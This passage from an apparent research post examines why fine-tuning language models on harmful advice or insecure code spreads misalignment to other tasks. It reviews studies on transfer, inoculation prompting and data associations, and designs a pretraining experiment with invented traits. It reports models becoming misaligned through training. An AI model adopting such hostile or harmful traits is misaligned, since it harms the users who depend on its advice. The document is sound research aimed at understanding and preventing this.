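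This experiment changed a marginal frequency but not an association. As in the smaller world, we drew each pretraining example's type independently, so the lift between tasks is 1 for all four networks. The transfer from the hardest task still roughly doubled, so frequency can affect transfer by itself. This is another reason to compare equally common traits when we test the null model.

### Transfer follows the task more than the subject

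In the same artificial world, Askin and colleagues also measured where the second type of answer spreads after a network is fine-tuned on the easiest task in one domain. On that task, the second type became 37 percentage points more common, averaged over all domains. It rose by 21 to 37 points even in two domains that were absent from training. On two other tasks that also depend on the position or frequency of steps, it rose by 41 and 34 points. On the other five tasks they reported, it rose by only 0 to 5 points.

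They found a similar pattern in ordinary language. They fine-tuned three assistant models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful answers about medicine, finance or sport. In each subject, the assistant gave advice, taught a concept, criticised a text or summarised one. Misalignment usually spread more readily to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. Advice and teaching affected each other strongly, possibly because both let the assistant tell the user what to do.

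This suggests that, for counting associations, a text's function may matter more than its topic. A search for documents that mention both medicine and finance would miss the similarity between a piece of bad medical advice and a piece of bad financial advice. Page-type labels, like those Wettig and colleagues gave to web documents, may be more useful than topic labels, although "advice" is still a much broader category than "advice that sounds helpful but is dangerous".

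The artificial networks also spread the second type of answer further when they had learned the fine-tuned task well. A controlled experiment should therefore check that its models have learned each trait about equally well. Otherwise, a corpus might seem to produce little transfer only because the model had not learned the trait well.

### Frequency is not association

The experiments by Tice and colleagues and Askin and colleagues vary how often something appears in the corpus, but the web-text explanation of emergent misalignment is about how often two things appear together. In the latent-source formula, frequency affects the prior, while association affects the likelihood ratio. We could make hostile text ten times as common without making it more likely to appear next to insecure code, or move all the existing hostile text next to insecure code without adding more of either.

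The synthetic documents about AI changed how often AI systems appear alongside misaligned behaviour, which probably explains why the models made different choices when a prompt described them as AI assistants. But the researchers fine-tuned the models on bad advice, and the documents were not designed to change how often bad advice appears with hostility.

*LECAT*, the study with the poor "valins" described earlier, varied the wording of a link. Mun and colleagues added a passage after every 100 samples in each corpus. Some versions of the corpus only repeated the link, while others gave context for why it did or didn't hold in a particular case.

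Mun and colleagues tested whether the models became more confident of the link when the context strengthened it. For example, if we hear that an aeroplane has strong engines, we expect it to be fast. The model trained on plain repetition became more confident in 3% of checks, and the one trained on explained cases in 62%. Corpora with a similar number of added passages can therefore teach models quite different things, so an experiment on co-occurrence should keep the wording as similar as possible in every corpus. The researchers did not fine-tune these models on one trait and measure another.

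### Alice writes in capitals and Bob speaks Spanish

In *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), an association that the researchers created does change the effect of later fine-tuning. Their technique adds an instruction to the fine-tuning examples, asking for a trait they don't want the model to adopt generally. For example, they fine-tuned models on Spanish answers in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When tested without that instruction, the models answered in English but still often used capitals. The instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to speak Spanish everywhere.

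One experiment replaced the instruction with an invented association. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen assistant to write in capitals after the prompt "You are Alice." and in Spanish after "You are Bob." Then they fine-tuned it on capitalised Spanish answers with one of these prompts in front, and tested it with a neutral prompt. If the association works like the instruction, the Bob prompt should stop the Spanish from spreading to the neutral prompt, and the Alice prompt should do the same for the capitals.

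Both prompts had an effect in the expected direction, which such prompts did not have before the model learned the association. The Bob prompt worked about as well as directly telling the model to speak Spanish, while the Alice prompt had a weaker effect. The model should have learned to give uncapitalised Spanish answers, but their average log-probability levelled off at around −5, a probability of about 0.7%.

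This is good evidence that a learned association can change how fine-tuning generalises, which is the causal step that the web-text explanation depends on. But it falls well short of establishing that explanation. The model learned the association in fine-tuning, in the same format as the later test, rather than from scattered web documents. Both traits were also in the second round of training data, and the association only affected which of them spread, whereas in the insecure-code experiment the hostility was absent from the training data. Apparently similar training also produced associations of very different strength for Alice and Bob, which is another reason for caution.

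We can compare the five experiments as follows:

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Did they change how often two things go together? | Did they fine-tune on one trait and measure another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Amount of text about AI, and how AI behaves in it | Only for AI and its behaviour | Yes |
| Askin and colleagues | Share of second-type answers | No | Yes, between tasks |
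| Mun and colleagues | How passages express a link | Not as the main variable | No |
| Nadkarni and colleagues | Joint mentions of names, or of professions and pronouns | Yes | No |
| Tan and colleagues | Link between a name and a style | Yes, but in fine-tuning | Partly |

A limited search found no experiment that changes only how often two traits appear together in a language model's pretraining corpus, then fine-tunes the model on one and measures the other. *An empirical study of task and feature correlations* (2025) uses a similar design for image networks. It joins two pictures side by side and varies how strongly their labels correlate, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then trains a network on the left labels and reuses that network for the right ones. This design varies an association directly, but labelling pictures is very different from taking on a trait.

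### An experiment that would vary only the association

We could run the missing experiment with invented traits, since no existing text would link them. Suppose trait A is measuring distances in "vorrels", and trait B is thanking the weather whenever someone says goodbye. Each appears in 10,000 of 1,000,000 documents, so chance predicts 100 documents with both. We then make four versions of the corpus:

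| Corpus | Only A | Only B | Both | Lift between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Together by chance | 9,900 | 9,900 | 100 | 1 |
| Often together | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50 |
| Linked through a third trait | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

The third trait, C, could be collecting brass keys. In the last corpus, it appears in 5,000 of the documents with A and 5,000 of the documents with B. In the other three, it also appears in 10,000 documents, but independently of A and B. The first and last corpora then contain the same amount of each trait and differ only in where C appears. Every corpus should express the traits in the same sentences, and its documents should have the same typical length and appear at the same points in training.

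Next, we fine-tune a copy of each model on a few hundred answers that use vorrels. These should be synthetic answers to questions, because Vetter and colleagues found that this format caused misalignment more reliably than web documents. None of the training conversations should include a goodbye. Otherwise, the assistant would either show trait B or visibly fail to, and we would be training B directly. In the test, users say goodbye, and we count how often the model thanks the weather.

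Fine-tuning on anything might make the model's goodbyes stranger, so we fine-tune another copy on a fourth invented trait, D, which is as common as A but unrelated to B. We then subtract the rise in B after training on D from the rise in B after training on A. We should also repeat the experiment with the traits in different roles, in case vorrels and the weather are related in some way we overlooked.

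Another corpus could test whether to count co-occurrence by speaker instead of by document. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across documents from one speaker. We could give each of 5,000 named speakers one document with trait A and another with trait B, so that the traits never share a document but often share a speaker. If a model pretrained on this corpus shows more of B after fine-tuning on A, counting by document would miss an association that the model had learned, with the speaker's name as the third item connecting the traits.

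### What each account predicts

The web-text explanation predicts that B will rise most when the traits often appear together in the pretraining corpus, and won't rise beyond drift when they appear together only as often as expected by chance. If indirect associations matter, B should also rise in the model pretrained on the corpus that links A and B through C, though probably by less.

The latent-source formula also lets us predict numbers. In the corpus where the traits often appear together, A appears in 50% of the documents with B and about 0.5% of the others, so the likelihood ratio is 99. Suppose the model thanks the weather in 1% of goodbyes before fine-tuning and in about 9% afterwards. The odds have then risen about tenfold, which means that *k*, the effective number of examples, is about 0.5. We can use the same *k* to predict the results for corpora with other joint counts:

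| Documents with both traits | Lift | Likelihood ratio | Predicted rate of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3 | 3.06 | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 11 | 3.2% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 99 | 9.1% |

These would be real predictions, since we would set *k* from one corpus before looking at the others. The table also shows that a weak association would be hard to detect. If insecure code and hostility have a lift of 3 on the web, the equivalent change here is from 1.0% to 1.7%, and we would need thousands of answers to measure it reliably. For traits that never appear together, the formula predicts that B disappears, and we would need at least several hundred answers to distinguish that from the original 1%.

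The ease account predicts little transfer between invented traits with nothing in common, and about the same amount in every corpus. But it can explain a difference between corpora if learning the two traits together in pretraining leads a model to represent them with shared signals, so that one small change affects both. The two accounts would then describe the same process at different stages. We could test this by checking whether the two traits have more similar directions in the model's internal activity when they often appear together in the corpus.

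If emergent misalignment is an erosion of safety training, a base model with no such training should show no transfer, whichever corpus it was pretrained on. To test this account fairly, we could repeat the experiment after training each model to suppress both traits. The account would then predict that B rises in every model, because fine-tuning on A weakens the restraint that also suppresses B.

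If B rises no more when the traits often appear together than when they do so by chance, I think this would be strong evidence against the web-text explanation, provided the models had learned both traits well, because a lift of 50 should easily be enough to produce an effect. A larger rise in B would be weaker evidence for the explanation, because it would only show that corpus associations *can* cause transfer. We would still have to measure how strongly real web text associates insecure code with hostility.

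### The cost, and a cheaper route

Each pretraining run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on H100s, a type of Nvidia chip for AI training. Four corpora at that scale would take about 80,000 hours, and training on each one three times would take 240,000. The repeats matter because Nadkarni and colleagues got somewhat different results even when they trained the same snapshot on the same documents in the same order, which they attribute to noise from spreading the work across many chips.

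A corpus of 1,000,000 documents doesn't need a model that large. Mun and colleagues used about 2.1 million short samples for their 68-million-parameter model, so a first version of our experiment could take fairly little compute. For larger models, *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) suggests combining many pretraining experiments in a single run. It combined ten in a run on 210 billion tokens, with models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, and changed only 1.8% of the training data. Five of the ten repeated earlier studies, and all five gave broadly the same results.

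We could use this approach to put many pairs of invented traits into one corpus, each with a different joint count. With 20 pairs, 10,000 documents per trait and about 1,000 tokens per document, the traits would take up at most 400 million tokens, or about 0.2% of the corpus. In a second run, we would reassign the joint counts among the pairs, so that pairs that often appeared together in the first corpus rarely did in the second. A corpus of this size would have about 210 million documents, so we would expect only about half a joint document per pair by chance. The "never" and "chance" conditions would therefore be practically the same, so joint counts of 0, 50, 500 and 5,000 would be more informative.

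The pairs might affect one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested for such interactions, which they found to be negligible, by continuing the pretraining of existing models. But their experiments covered subjects as different as memorised text, mathematical puzzles and hidden triggers. Forty invented habits are much more alike, and a model might learn that they all belong to the same sort of odd document. Training on any one of them could then raise all the others, so we would have to compare pairs within the same model.

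It may also be possible to add the traits late in pretraining. Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens of text about aligned AI, mixed with the same amount of ordinary data, in the final 1% of base-model training. After assistant training, the misalignment rate was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when similar text was present throughout. Their full run used about 550 billion tokens, so training on one billion would take roughly 36 H100 hours if compute is proportional to tokens, which is little enough to repeat many times. But a model may use what it learned at the very end differently from what it learned gradually, so at least one full run would be a useful check.

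### Would a small model generalise in the same way?

An experiment on small models could also give the wrong answer, because they sometimes generalise differently from large ones. Wen and colleagues found that small Olmo 3 models tended to switch later and less steadily than large ones from copying surface patterns to solving the underlying task, and sometimes never did. In one letter-counting test, where the answers in the worked examples followed a misleading pattern, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy stayed near 0% throughout pretraining. The 32-billion-parameter model often solved such problems, but not reliably. On a similar arithmetic test, its accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

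Association itself may also matter more in larger models. Among the Pythia models that Mun and colleagues tested, the weak link between PMI and flexible use of an association appeared only in those with at least 1 billion parameters, and was statistically significant only in the largest. This weak evidence suggests that an experiment on a very small model could miss an effect that exists in larger ones.

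We should therefore run the experiment at several model sizes. If transfer grows with size in models pretrained on the corpus where the traits often appear together, a small or absent effect at 68 million parameters would be weak evidence about GPT-4o. We should also fine-tune several snapshots from each pretraining run instead of only the last one. With swings like those in the arithmetic test, two corpora could seem to produce different amounts of transfer just because of when each pretraining run stopped.
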